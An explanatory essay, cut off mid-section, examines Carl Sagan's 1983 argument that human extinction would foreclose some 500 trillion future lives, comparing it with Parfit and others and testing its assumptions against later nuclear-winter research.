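# Carl Sagan's argument that human extinction forecloses all future generations

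## What did Sagan argue in 1983?

Carl Sagan (1934–1996) was an American astronomer and Cornell professor, widely known for his television series *Cosmos*. In the winter of 1983/84 he published *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* in *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international policy. Most of the article is about climate and weapons, but one page is about ethics. There Sagan argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than its death toll suggests, because it would also prevent all later generations from being born. He put their number at about 500 trillion people. On that count, he wrote, the stakes of extinction are a million times those of a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions.

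Extinction here means the death of every human being. Near-extinction means a catastrophe that kills most of humanity but leaves survivors who could rebuild. Future people are those who will be born if humanity survives.

### Nuclear winter

*Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983), an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, grew out of a discovery about dust on Mars. The American spacecraft Mariner 9 reached the planet in 1971, during a storm that covered all of it. Sagan recalled that he and his colleagues saw the dust absorb sunlight and warm the air around it, while the ground below, in partial darkness, grew much colder than usual. They applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth, found that it matched the measured cooling, and turned to nuclear war. Explosions at ground level would throw up dust. Burning cities and forests would add huge quantities of smoke, as the scientists Paul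 Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out. Nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that this smoke and dust could cause over much of the Earth.

Sagan's co-authors were Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, and the study is known as TTAPS, from the initials of all five surnames. Sagan contributed little of the science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The others needed his fame, and he also persuaded the director of the NASA laboratory where three of them worked to drop his objections.

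The group simulated several dozen hypothetical nuclear wars on a computer. The baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), with about 10,400 explosions and a fifth of the yield falling on cities and industry. In the model, sunlight at the ground dropped to a few percent of normal. Temperatures inland fell to about −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Sagan expected the cold to destroy virtually all crops and farm animals in the Northern Hemisphere, and most of the human survivors to starve. In the scientific paper *Nuclear Winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) gave a temperature range of −15 to −25 °C for many wars of several thousand megatons and called their results "necessarily imprecise".

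Sagan found the result for a much smaller war the most striking. In this case, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each set fire to the centres of 100 cities. Their combined yield is 100 megatons, under one percent of that of the world's strategic arsenals, yet the smoke alone would cause cold and darkness almost as severe as in the baseline case. He inferred a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war could trigger the climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

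The model was one-dimensional. It tracked how smoke and dust moved vertically through the atmosphere, but not how they spread across latitudes and longitudes, and three-dimensional models came only later. Sagan reported preliminary estimates that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30 percent, to a drop of 30 °C where the model gave 40 °C. He left out this correction "to provide a small margin of safety", and he also left out two effects that might have kept the sky dark for longer. When Sagan and others presented the projections at a conference in Washington that autumn, the physicist Edward Teller, a developer of the hydrogen bomb, called them premature. Time magazine reported that Teller's associates at the Livermore weapons laboratory suspected the projections were two or three times too severe.

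The predicted temperatures alone did not show that everyone would die, so for that step Sagan relied on 40 biologists who had met in April 1983 to assess the TTAPS results. They thought that eventually there might be no human survivors in the Northern Hemisphere. They added that almost any realistic nuclear exchange between the superpowers was likely to change the environment enough to cause a mass extinction at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs, and that in that event the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded". Smithsonian magazine includes this last phrase in a quotation from the TTAPS paper, but Sagan credits it to the biologists. In that paper, Turco and colleagues warned only of "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species".

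The biologists gave no probability of extinction. One of their leaders, Paul Ehrlich, told the Washington conference that at best small bands of hunters and gatherers would remain in the Southern Hemisphere, which would be near-extinction. Sagan's wording was slightly firmer than theirs. He wrote of a "real possibility" of extinction in *Parade* and of a "real danger" at the end of the *Foreign Affairs* article. He had expert opinion that extinction might happen, and his argument about future people needs no more than that, because it concerns how bad extinction would be if it came.

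### The count of future people

The *Parade* article, published on October 30, 1983, went to more than 10 million Americans. In it Sagan warned that humans had put their own species in jeopardy, but he did not count the people who would never be born. He saved that count for *Foreign Affairs*, whose readers he expected to be harder to persuade. He noted there that some policymakers had dismissed talk of extinction, including in popular books such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, as alarmist or irrelevant.

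Sagan began with an argument he wanted to reject, made by people he did not name, that killing everyone differs from killing several hundred million people by only a factor of ten. That is right if only the number of deaths matters, since the world had a little under 5 billion people, about ten times 500 million. Somebody who reasons this way can fully accept the climate study and still conclude that it makes a terrible prospect ten times worse, which may not seem enough to overturn a national strategy.

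Sagan replied that counting only those who die in the war leaves out most of what the war does, because a nuclear war puts all of our descendants at risk. "If we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms", he wrote, he would be sure to include the people in future generations who would not be born. To estimate their number, he assumed a constant population, an average lifetime of about 100 years, and a future for humanity of roughly ten million years, which he gave as typical for a successful species.

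Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years, one after another. The sum is then:

5 billion people alive at a time × 100,000 lifetimes = 500 trillion people

Sagan's total of 500 trillion future people implies a population of 5 billion. He doesn't state that figure, but it is close to the world population when he wrote. He also gives no exact death toll for the smaller war, saying only that it kills "hundreds of millions". Dividing 500 trillion by 500 million gives his factor of one million. The exact toll hardly matters for an argument about orders of magnitude. With 300 million deaths the factor would be about 1.7 million, and with the 1.1 billion immediate deaths that a World Health Organization study had estimated, it would be about 450,000.

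The five billion people alive on the day of the war also add little to the total, since they are one part in 100,000 of 500 trillion. The ratio between the losses from extinction and those from a smaller war doesn't depend on the size of the population, as long as the smaller war kills the same share of it. Doubling the population doubles the number of future people, but it also doubles the number killed by a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Sagan's factor of a million is the critics' factor of ten multiplied by the 100,000 lifetimes.

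The smaller war in this comparison kills 500 million of 5 billion people, a tenth of humanity, and is much smaller than the war in the rest of the article. Sagan did not compare extinction with near-extinction, although he thought a nuclear winter might well cut the human population to prehistoric levels without ending it. If his arithmetic is extended to a war that killed 99 percent of people, extinction would still be about 100,000 times worse, provided that the survivors' descendants eventually brought the population back to 5 billion.

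That proviso also applies to the comparison Sagan did make. The hundreds of millions who die in the smaller war would have had descendants too, but he counts none of them as lost. In effect, he assumes that the population recovers soon after the war. If it instead stayed a tenth smaller for the whole ten million years, 50 trillion fewer people would live, and extinction would again be only ten times as bad. Recovery is more plausible, since human populations have grown back after past wars and plagues. But the millionfold figure depends on that assumption, which Sagan does not mention.

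Sagan also gave a person who is never born the same weight as a person killed in the war. His calculation makes no sense otherwise, because it compares a number of missing births with a number of deaths. He did not defend this assumption. The main moral question his argument raises is whether it is a loss at all if somebody never comes to exist, and he wrote as though the answer were obvious.

Sagan's calculation also leaves out probability. A few paragraphs earlier he had said that in so grave a matter it is wise to contemplate the worst, especially when its probability "is not extremely small", but he did not develop the point. If a reader accepts the factor of a million and also weighs outcomes by their probability, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count for as much as the certain deaths of 500 million people. Sagan did not draw that conclusion, which is much more demanding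 than his claim about the size of the stakes.

As the "if" at the start of his sentence indicates, Sagan did not insist that extinction be measured in lives. He wrote that it would also destroy science and culture, the long history of evolution on Earth, and the meaning of our ancestors' lives, since they had helped to make a future for their descendants. The thought about ancestors seems to be that they worked partly for those who would come after them, so extinction would take away some of the point of what they did. Sagan listed these losses in a single sentence and did not try to put numbers on them. He also wrote that "Extinction is the undoing of the human enterprise", a claim that does not depend on how many people would have lived. These other losses make his case less dependent on the 500 trillion figure. Somebody who doubts that unborn people can lose anything may still agree that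 the end of all science, or of everything earlier generations were building, is a different kind of loss from hundreds of millions of deaths.

### What the argument does in the article

The passage opens the article's policy section, and Sagan immediately limited how much his case relied on it. He wrote that, for him, the climate results raised the stakes of nuclear war enormously. But he recognised that others, including some policymakers, felt that a higher death toll had little bearing on policy. Those readers might still accept that nuclear winter called for changes in strategic doctrine, so he set out the strategic implications for them to weigh too.

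Sagan argued that a first strike would need at least 2,200 warheads, and perhaps as many as 4,500, to destroy the other side's missile silos, bomber bases and command posts. An attack of that size would be near the climatic threshold or well over it. The cold and dark would reach the attacker's own country even if the victim never fired back, so the first strike would amount to national suicide. Even a general who cares nothing about people in the distant future would have strong reason to take that seriously.

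Sagan also argued that missile defences would not remove the danger, because the arsenals were so large that the 5 to 30 percent of warheads which even optimists expected to get through could set off a nuclear winter. Shelters for the citizens of the warring countries would not protect anyone else. Warheads that burrow underground before they explode would start few fires, and Sagan granted that a world with only a small number of these would be much safer for the climate. But he objected that they would also be ideal for a first strike, and that the years spent switching to them would be dangerous.

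Sagan mainly recommended cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90 percent, to below the threshold. The former diplomat George Kennan had proposed halving them at first and eventually cutting them by more than 84 percent. Sagan thought about a thousand warheads would be plenty for deterrence, since arsenals of roughly that size had been considered an unmistakable deterrent in the 1950s and 1960s.

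Because the potential loss was so large, Sagan wanted a world in which the climatic catastrophe could not happen, whatever leaders and machines might do. He favoured steps that would make it less likely, such as better communications between governments and more stable weapons, and these might be enough if extinction were only ten times worse than a more limited nuclear war. But in his summary he gave "the magnitude of the potential loss" as the reason why declarations and mechanical safeguards could never be adequate. He also appealed to the stakes when he wrote that a prudent nuclear power should spend more each year on preventing nuclear war than on all its military forces. The United States was then spending about 10,000 times as much on its Department of Defense as on its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

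Counting future people strengthens the case for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, but the case could still be made without them. Nuclear winter threatened billions of people who were already alive, many of them in countries not involved in the conflict, and someone who counted only those people could want the same treaty.

The public controversy that followed was mostly about the climate and Sagan himself. He debated nuclear winter before Congress in 1984. Smithsonian magazine describes a dispute in which he and Teller both testified and Teller defended President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, but its account does not mention the 500 trillion future people. In March 1985 Sagan attacked a new Pentagon study before two House subcommittees. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reported that the Defense Department now acknowledged that nuclear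 war could cause a freeze that would end civilisation, but saw no need to re-examine nuclear strategy. The sceptics Sagan had tried to accommodate in *Foreign Affairs*, by contrast, had been willing to reconsider their doctrine. Sagan said that in his graduate seminar he would have given the study a D, or perhaps a C minus if he was in a good mood.

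## Was Sagan the first, and how does his argument compare with Parfit's?

Sagan was not the first to argue that human extinction would be worse than its death toll alone would suggest. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick said something close to this in passing, and Jonathan Schell gave the argument a chapter of a book in 1982, the year before Sagan's article. Sagan added an estimate of how many future people would never be born. Derek Parfit's version is the best known in philosophy. He finished it before Sagan's article came out and published it some months afterwards.

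### Sidgwick and Schell

Sidgwick was a classical utilitarian, who judged acts by the total happiness they produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes his main book, *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, as in many ways the culmination of that tradition. In the book, he asked whether it can be right to do something that would do great harm if everybody did it, and he used celibacy as an example. If everyone refused to have children, he wrote, that would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, at least on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He thought one person could still choose celibacy, because there was no danger that the population would run short. The claim about extinction was only a step in his argument about exceptions to moral rules, and he didn't defend it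 further.

Nobody dies early in Sidgwick's example, so the crime consists entirely of the lost happiness of people who never come to exist. Parfit later reported Sidgwick as having said that "the destruction of mankind" would be the greatest crime, which adds killing to the example. A classical utilitarian would think this a minor change, since the loss from one generation's deaths is small compared with the loss of all later happiness. But Sidgwick's original wording is closer to Sagan's point about people who would never be born.

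Academic philosophers were discussing the matter directly by the late 1970s. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen lists writers who explain why extinction would be bad by pointing to the great number of flourishing lives the future could hold. The earliest he lists are Gregory Kavka and Richard Sikora, who both wrote in 1978, five years before Sagan's article.

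Schell, an American journalist, brought the subject to a much larger public. His articles ran in *The New Yorker* in February 1982 and came out in April as a book, *The Fate of the Earth*. Its middle chapter is called "The Second Death" (Schell, 1982). The first death is the one each person faces, and the second is the death of mankind. A nuclear war that killed everyone would bring both at once, and Schell worried that readers already overwhelmed by billions of deaths would not notice a further loss, "the cancellation of all future generations of human beings". He thought this second loss was in a sense even larger than the first.

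Schell imagined two catastrophes to separate the two losses. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million survivors on a habitable planet, and their descendants perhaps one day restore the population. In the second, a substance gets into the environment and sterilises everyone without harming them in any other way. Nobody dies early, but the population slowly shrinks until the species is extinct.

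The example shows that the two losses are distinct, but not that the second one matters. Schell saw the difficulty. If preventing the birth of countless people is a crime, he asked, against whom is it committed? The unborn are not yet persons, and he admitted that they can seem to have only a shadowy existence. His answer relied less on them than on the common world, a term he took from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. It covers everything that people enter at birth and leave behind when they die, including institutions, cities, works of art, thought and science. The common world outlasts any individual but would end with the species. Sagan made a similar point when he remarked that extinction would damage the significance of our ancestors' lives. McMahan, whose own essay is discussed below, judged that Schell had explained the importance of future generations without justifying it, because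 his crucial assumptions were "both controversial and undefended".

Schell wrote of an infinite number of possible people and did not try to measure the loss. In *The Fate of the Earth*, he called the significance of even a risk of extinction "immeasurably greater" than that of any other risk. The Australian academic Brian Martin (1983) listed this claim among the book's three basic claims in *The fate of extinction arguments*, an unpublished paper dated March of that year, and said that none of the three was new.

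Unlike Schell, Sagan gave a number, which suited a reply to opponents who had put the difference at a factor of ten. He kept their scale and showed that counting future people raised the factor to a million, whereas calling extinction immeasurably worse would have abandoned that scale. A finite figure also makes the argument easier to check than Schell's language does, because anyone can ask whether ten million years is too long or how the result changes if the population falls.

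### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, put his version of the argument on the last two pages of the main text. Extinction, he wrote, would be much worse than most people think, and he asked the reader to compare three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population
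- a nuclear war that kills 100%

Everyone can agree that the war that kills 99% is worse than peace and that the war that kills everyone is worse still. The question in the three-outcomes comparison is which of the two differences is greater. Parfit wrote that most people believe it is the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater". He offered no evidence about what most people believe, though researchers have since asked people the question.

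Parfit's reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. He compared the whole history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. Taking civilisation to be 5,000 years old and the whole history to be a billion years, that fraction is about 0.4 seconds. On Sagan's shorter span of ten million years, it would be about 43 seconds.

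Parfit then said that two very different groups would accept his view. Classical utilitarians would accept it because extinction would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick had called "ideal goods", which Parfit listed as the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a wholly just worldwide community. For this group, the highest achievements matter most, and extinction would prevent them because they would come in future centuries.

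The passage comes from a section titled "How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning", which is about progress in ethics rather than nuclear policy. Parfit argued there that ethics could still progress greatly. He thought that few people who did not believe in God had ever made ethics their life's work, and that many had begun to study it systematically without religious assumptions only in about 1960. He considered non-religious ethics the least advanced of the arts and sciences and therefore the one that could progress most, but extinction would end it soon after it had begun.

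### How the two arguments differ

Parfit's example is a better test than Sagan's of whether future people matter. Sagan's smaller war kills about a tenth of humanity, so someone who counts only deaths will already agree that extinction is ten times worse. In Parfit's example, the same person has to say that going from killing 99% of people to killing everyone hardly matters. With a world population of 5 billion, a war that kills 99% causes 4.95 billion deaths, and killing everyone adds 50 million. Measured in deaths, the difference between peace and that war is 99 times the difference between that war and extinction. Anyone who thinks the second difference is greater must care about something besides the number of people killed.

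Parfit did not put a number on how much greater the second difference is than the first. By Sagan's figures, it is about 100,000 times the first, provided that the population recovers after the war that kills 99%. With Parfit's billion years in place of Sagan's ten million, and the same static population, the number of future people rises to 50 quadrillion and the ratio to about ten million. Neither Parfit nor Sagan argued that the survivors would rebuild.

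The two time spans also measure different things. Sagan estimated how long humanity might last by analogy with other successful species. Parfit's billion years is how long Earth will remain habitable, and he said only that human history so far "may be" a tiny fraction of the total. His figure is closer to an upper limit for life on Earth than to a forecast, so multiplying it by a population, as in the last paragraph, goes further than he did.

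Sagan's and Parfit's arguments also differ about what is lost. Sagan counted people, each with the same weight. The utilitarians in Parfit's first group count happiness, so if many future lives are miserable, Sagan's total stays at 500 trillion while the sum of happiness shrinks or even falls below zero. Parfit later took this possibility seriously. Mogensen reports that Parfit ended the last book published in his lifetime by considering the value of all future history, good and bad together.

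People who value ideal goods don't need to count future lives to judge the loss, since a small population that lasted for a very long time might produce all the science and art they hope for. Sagan had also named science and culture as measures of the loss, but Parfit argued that extinction would be so bad by this measure because the best work is still to come. Sagan's list also includes our evolutionary past and our ancestors, and a person could care about those without expecting the future to surpass the past.

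Neither passage contains much argument. Sagan assumed that it is a loss if people are never born. Parfit had just spent about 90 pages on the ethics of future generations without finding the theory he needed, which he called Theory X. He wrote that until somebody found it, we would hold beliefs about these questions that we could not justify and knew to be inconsistent. This may be why he supported his view on extinction by pointing to two groups who would already accept it. The method works well for readers in either group, but it offers no argument to readers who think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

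### Did either influence the other?

The dates make it very unlikely that Parfit took the argument from Sagan. Parfit signed the acknowledgements of *Reasons and Persons* on 12 September 1983 and noted that the text would go to the printer the next day. Sagan and his colleagues had presented the climate findings to almost 100 scientists at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April, but they did not announce them publicly until 31 October and 1 November. The *Foreign Affairs* article followed that winter and Parfit's book came out in 1984, so Sagan was first in print by months. Sagan does not appear in Parfit's bibliography or index of names.

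There is also no sign that Sagan had seen Parfit's manuscript. He cited no philosopher for his argument about future people, and the readers he thanked were mostly scientists, strategists and former officials.

Both men knew of Schell. Sagan mentioned *The Fate of the Earth* in his article, though he did not credit it with the argument. Parfit listed it in his bibliography but did not discuss it. That proves little about Schell's influence on him, because he warned in his acknowledgements that a weak memory and poor notes had led him to present other people's ideas as his own. Schell's first catastrophe, in which a few million people survive a nuclear war, resembles Parfit's 99% case. But Parfit had read Sidgwick closely and was working on future generations, so he could have thought of the comparison without Schell.

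The work of the philosopher Jeff McMahan, then a research student at Cambridge, is a further reason to doubt that the argument had a single source. McMahan (1982) reviewed Schell's book that July under the title *The End of the Future*. In the spring of 1983 he wrote his own essay, which was published in 1986. *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* argued that it is "of the utmost moral importance" to ensure that future generations exist. He and Parfit read each other's work. Parfit listed the essay as forthcoming and thanked McMahan for help with the bibliography, and McMahan thanked Parfit for written comments.

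McMahan wrote before the theory of nuclear winter was known, and he reported that most scientists seemed to think extinction unlikely. In a note added later, he said the new findings had strengthened his argument. Parfit had also written of destroying mankind "as we now could" before the theory was announced. The moral argument did not come out of the climate research, although Sagan published the two together.

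Unlike Sagan, McMahan also combined the size of the loss with its probability. He compared existing nuclear deterrence policy with a policy under which the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and defended itself by other means. He accepted that disarmament would make Soviet domination more likely, but thought it would make nuclear war less likely. The worse nuclear war is compared with Soviet domination, the more added risk of domination McMahan could accept in return for a given cut in the risk of war. The chance that nuclear war would cause extinction, and so prevent future generations from existing, made it much worse. He concluded that disarmament was better than deterrence as then practised, but left open whether a much smaller nuclear arsenal might be better than either.

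### Existential risk and longtermism

Later philosophers have drawn more visibly on Parfit's version than on Sagan's. Mogensen's list of sources for the argument from the number of future lives continues from 1978 through Parfit to Nick Bostrom in 2003 and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, but does not include Sagan. Bostrom quoted Parfit's three-outcomes comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* in 2013. The philosopher John Leslie also had a personal link to Parfit, having commented on a full draft of *Reasons and Persons* before he published *The End of the World*, his 1996 book on the causes and ethics of human extinction.

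Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper for a risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The definition follows from the argument about the future. If extinction is so bad mainly because of what it would prevent, then anything else that permanently prevented most of it would be nearly as bad. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could qualify even if everyone survived. So could Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, if the survivors never rebuilt. A war that killed hundreds of millions would be terrible, but it would not qualify if humanity recovered.

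The term also covers causes other than nuclear war, such as asteroids, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and about one in ten from artificial intelligence that does not share human values. These are personal estimates, but if they are even roughly right, Sagan's reasoning now applies more strongly to artificial intelligence, which he did not discuss, than to nuclear war.

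Longtermism is the further view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. Somebody could accept everything Sagan and Parfit wrote about the badness of extinction and still reject longtermism, for example because they think nothing we do now will reliably change the odds, or that we owe more to people already alive. Longtermists have to show that present actions can make a predictable difference to the far future, and that this difference is large enough to compete with the good the same money and effort could do today.

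*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, includes a demanding version of the argument, by Greaves and William MacAskill. Their "strong longtermism" holds that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. They reach this conclusion by multiplying the value at stake by the probability of affecting it. If extinction would prevent 500 trillion lives, as Sagan estimated, then an action that reduced its probability by one in a billion would save 500,000 lives in expectation. A strong longtermist could choose that action over one certain to save 100,000 people now.

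## Could nuclear war end the species, and would 500 trillion people otherwise follow?

Research since 1983 still suggests that nuclear war could kill billions of people through famine, but the case that it could kill everyone has grown weaker. Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people is also uncertain, because it holds only if humanity otherwise survives for ten million years and its population never falls for long.

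### From nuclear winter to famine

The TTAPS group had only a one-dimensional model. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, atmospheric scientists who had studied nuclear winter from early on, used three-dimensional models that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in the same journal as Sagan's article, Thompson and Schneider (1986) concluded that the cooling would be milder and shorter. They gave the original apocalyptic conclusions "a vanishingly low level of probability". In 1988 Martin reported that they now called the likely effects a "nuclear autumn", but denied that this overturned the basic points about nuclear winter.

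A nuclear autumn could still ruin harvests. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, a contribution to an Institute of Medicine volume, cited studies of Canadian wheat and barley. The crops would survive a drop of two or three degrees Celsius in the growing season with little harm, but would fail completely if the temperature dropped one more degree. He wrote that most estimates of the midsummer drop over the continents were 10 to 25 °C, well below the 30 to 40 °C in his earlier *Foreign Affairs* article, though he wrote as if the estimates had hardly changed.

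Sagan wrote that it was hard to be at all certain whether nuclear war would cause human extinction. He cited two figures from an international study by several hundred scientists. If every country had to live on its own farming, without imported fuel, fertiliser or seed, the planet could feed about 10 percent of its population. If people had to live on wild food, as hunter-gatherers, it could feed about 50 million. These figures account only for the loss of agriculture, not for blast, radiation, cold or disease. But 50 million was about one percent of the population at the time, so even the lower figure would mean near-extinction rather than extinction.

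Martin thought the biologists' 1983 warning had never made a case for extinction. The biologists had taken one of the most severe wars in the climate study, applied its cooling over land to the whole globe, and listed hazards without explaining precisely how everybody would die. He offered Tasmania as a counterexample. The island is in the Southern Hemisphere, where the cooling would be weakest, and it has hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help a modest population through a failed harvest. Martin didn't show that Tasmanians would survive, but a claim of extinction has to establish that every such refuge would fail.

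The best-known recent estimate of deaths comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*. They modelled six wars that put 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and how the colder, darker climate would affect major crops and wild fish. Surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C, and Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported that the effects could last a decade or more. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. In the largest case, 4,400 weapons killed 360 million people directly, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, so famine caused more than nine-tenths of the deaths.

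The researchers estimated deaths from lost harvests by assuming that international trade stopped and calculating how many people the remaining food could keep alive on a minimum diet. They counted the rest as dead. Under this method, some people survive as long as anyone still produces food, and even the largest war leaves about a billion people or more alive. The study therefore strongly supports Sagan's fear for countries far from the fighting, but we can't use it to determine whether the last billion would also die.

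Scientists also dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, compare the famine estimates with the work of Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and a milder outcome. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests explain part of the split, but even if they do, that does not show which side is right about the physics.

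*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, proposed four war scenarios for future study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals hold. The committee ran no models, left out radioactive fallout, and did not estimate how any of the four scenarios would affect the climate or the food supply. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, with the largest gaps in knowledge about how cities would burn and how people would respond. The review therefore supports neither side, and the estimate of 5 billion deaths remains the result of one set of assumptions about fire and smoke.

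A United Nations panel of 21 experts is now studying the same questions, including the effects of radiation. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), and the work was still under way when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) came out in November. In October a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named two threats that could end humanity by 2100: nuclear war with famine, and malicious use of artificial intelligence. Lay (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity*, reported that the commission considered both unlikely. The commission had no historical record to model, and Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced its figures to a 2022 tournament in which 89 skilled forecasters and 80 subject experts estimated the odds of catastrophe. One of the commission's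 chairs called the risk of extinction "non-zero", which is hardly more definite than the biologists' 1983 statement that it "cannot be excluded".

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. A war that killed 5 billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would still leave far more people alive than there were for most of the species' past. Whether Sagan's future people were ever born would then depend on what the survivors did.

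### How many people might follow?

Sagan reached 500 trillion by multiplying 5 billion people by 100,000 lifetimes of a century each. The length of the future matters most in this calculation and is the hardest assumption to defend. Sagan used ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) instead used one million years, based on the typical mammal species, for which published estimates range from 0.6 to 1.7 million. That change alone cuts Sagan's total to 50 trillion and his factor of a million to 100,000.

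Our World in Data nevertheless arrived at 100 trillion. Changing Sagan's inputs one after another shows why:

| Change | Future people |
|---|---|
| Sagan's figures | 500 trillion |
| The species lasts one million years | 50 trillion |
| 200,000 of those years have already passed | 40 trillion |
| 11 billion people are alive at a time | 88 trillion |
| People live 88 years on average | 100 trillion |

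The last step makes the total depend on how long people live. Shorter lives raise the total because more of them fit into the same period, even though the number of people alive at any moment stays the same. If people lived to 200, Sagan's total would halve, but it would be strange to conclude that extinction had become half as bad. Counting years lived instead of people would avoid this problem.

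Neither the million years nor the ten million is a forecast. Our World in Data points out that humans could die out sooner than a typical mammal species because they can destroy themselves, or last longer because they can watch for asteroids. If they lasted as long as the Earth stays habitable, about a billion years, the same population would produce 125 quadrillion births. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom also used a billion years, but with only one billion people alive at a time, and got 10 quadrillion lives. Toby Newberry's 2021 report for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, *How Many Lives Does the Future Hold?*, gives about 100 trillion lives if humans stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species. Newberry's totals are more than ten billion times higher for futures in which people settle space or live as computer programs.

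The estimates differ almost entirely because of their assumptions about where people will live and for how long. Estimates of how many people will be alive on Earth at one time vary by a factor of about ten, while estimates of how long humanity will last vary by a factor of a thousand, even without space travel. Sagan's 500 trillion is therefore a moderate figure. It requires only technology that existed in 1983, but it also requires a stable world for ten million years. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) think a civilisation like today's is unlikely to last that long in anything like its present state. They also note that our descendants would probably become a different species over such periods, so the count also assumes that those descendants matter as we do.

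### Shrinking populations and failed recoveries

A static population looks like a less cautious assumption now than it did in 1983, when people worried about overpopulation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that research increasingly points to world population peaking within this century and then declining. In *With a Whimper*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, argue that if people in most of the world go on having fewer than about two children each, the population will keep shrinking rather than level off. The large future that longtermists hope for would then disappear without any catastrophe.

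A simple calculation shows how fast this would happen. Suppose women have about 1.7 children each, so that every generation is a fifth smaller than the one before. About 4 billion children are born in the course of 30 years at present rates. The later generations then add up as follows:

4 billion × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 16 billion people

That is about one thirty-thousandth of Sagan's total. A population of 10 billion would fall to just over a million after 40 generations, or about 1,200 years.

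Fertility may not stay low for a thousand years, because governments might find ways to raise it, or groups that have large families might come to make up most of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that no automatic mechanism brings birth rates back to the replacement level. They need to show only that a stable population would require an explanation, which Sagan didn't give, not that decline will continue forever.

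Sagan's factor of a million also depends on the population recovering after the smaller war. If the population stayed a tenth smaller permanently, the factor would fall back to ten. Constant low fertility would have the same effect, because a war that killed a tenth of humanity would also make every later generation a tenth smaller.

The comparison also depends on how quickly the population recovers. Suppose the war kills 500 million people and the population climbs steadily back to 5 billion over a thousand years. About 2.5 billion people who would have lived in that period are never born. If we count them as Sagan counts future people, the total loss is 3 billion lives, and extinction is about 170,000 times worse. Such a delay reduces Sagan's factor without changing his conclusion.

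If nuclear war nearly wiped out humanity, the number of future people lost would depend mainly on whether the survivors rebuilt civilisation. If the population stayed at 50 million hunter-gatherers for the whole ten million years, 99 percent of Sagan's future people would never exist, and extinction would be barely worse than the war. Baum and colleagues therefore separate Sagan's and Parfit's priority, preventing extinction, from Bostrom's broader one of preventing any catastrophe that would do lasting harm to civilisation. Bostrom's priority fits the present evidence better, because famine after a nuclear war seems much more likely to kill most people than everyone. Stores of seed and knowledge that helped survivors farm again might protect more future people than a shelter meant to save the last few thousand.

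### The risk of extinction in later centuries

Sagan's sum also treats humanity as safe once it has avoided nuclear war. In reality each later century would bring its own chance of extinction, from war or from something else. Suppose that chance is always *r*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of further centuries:

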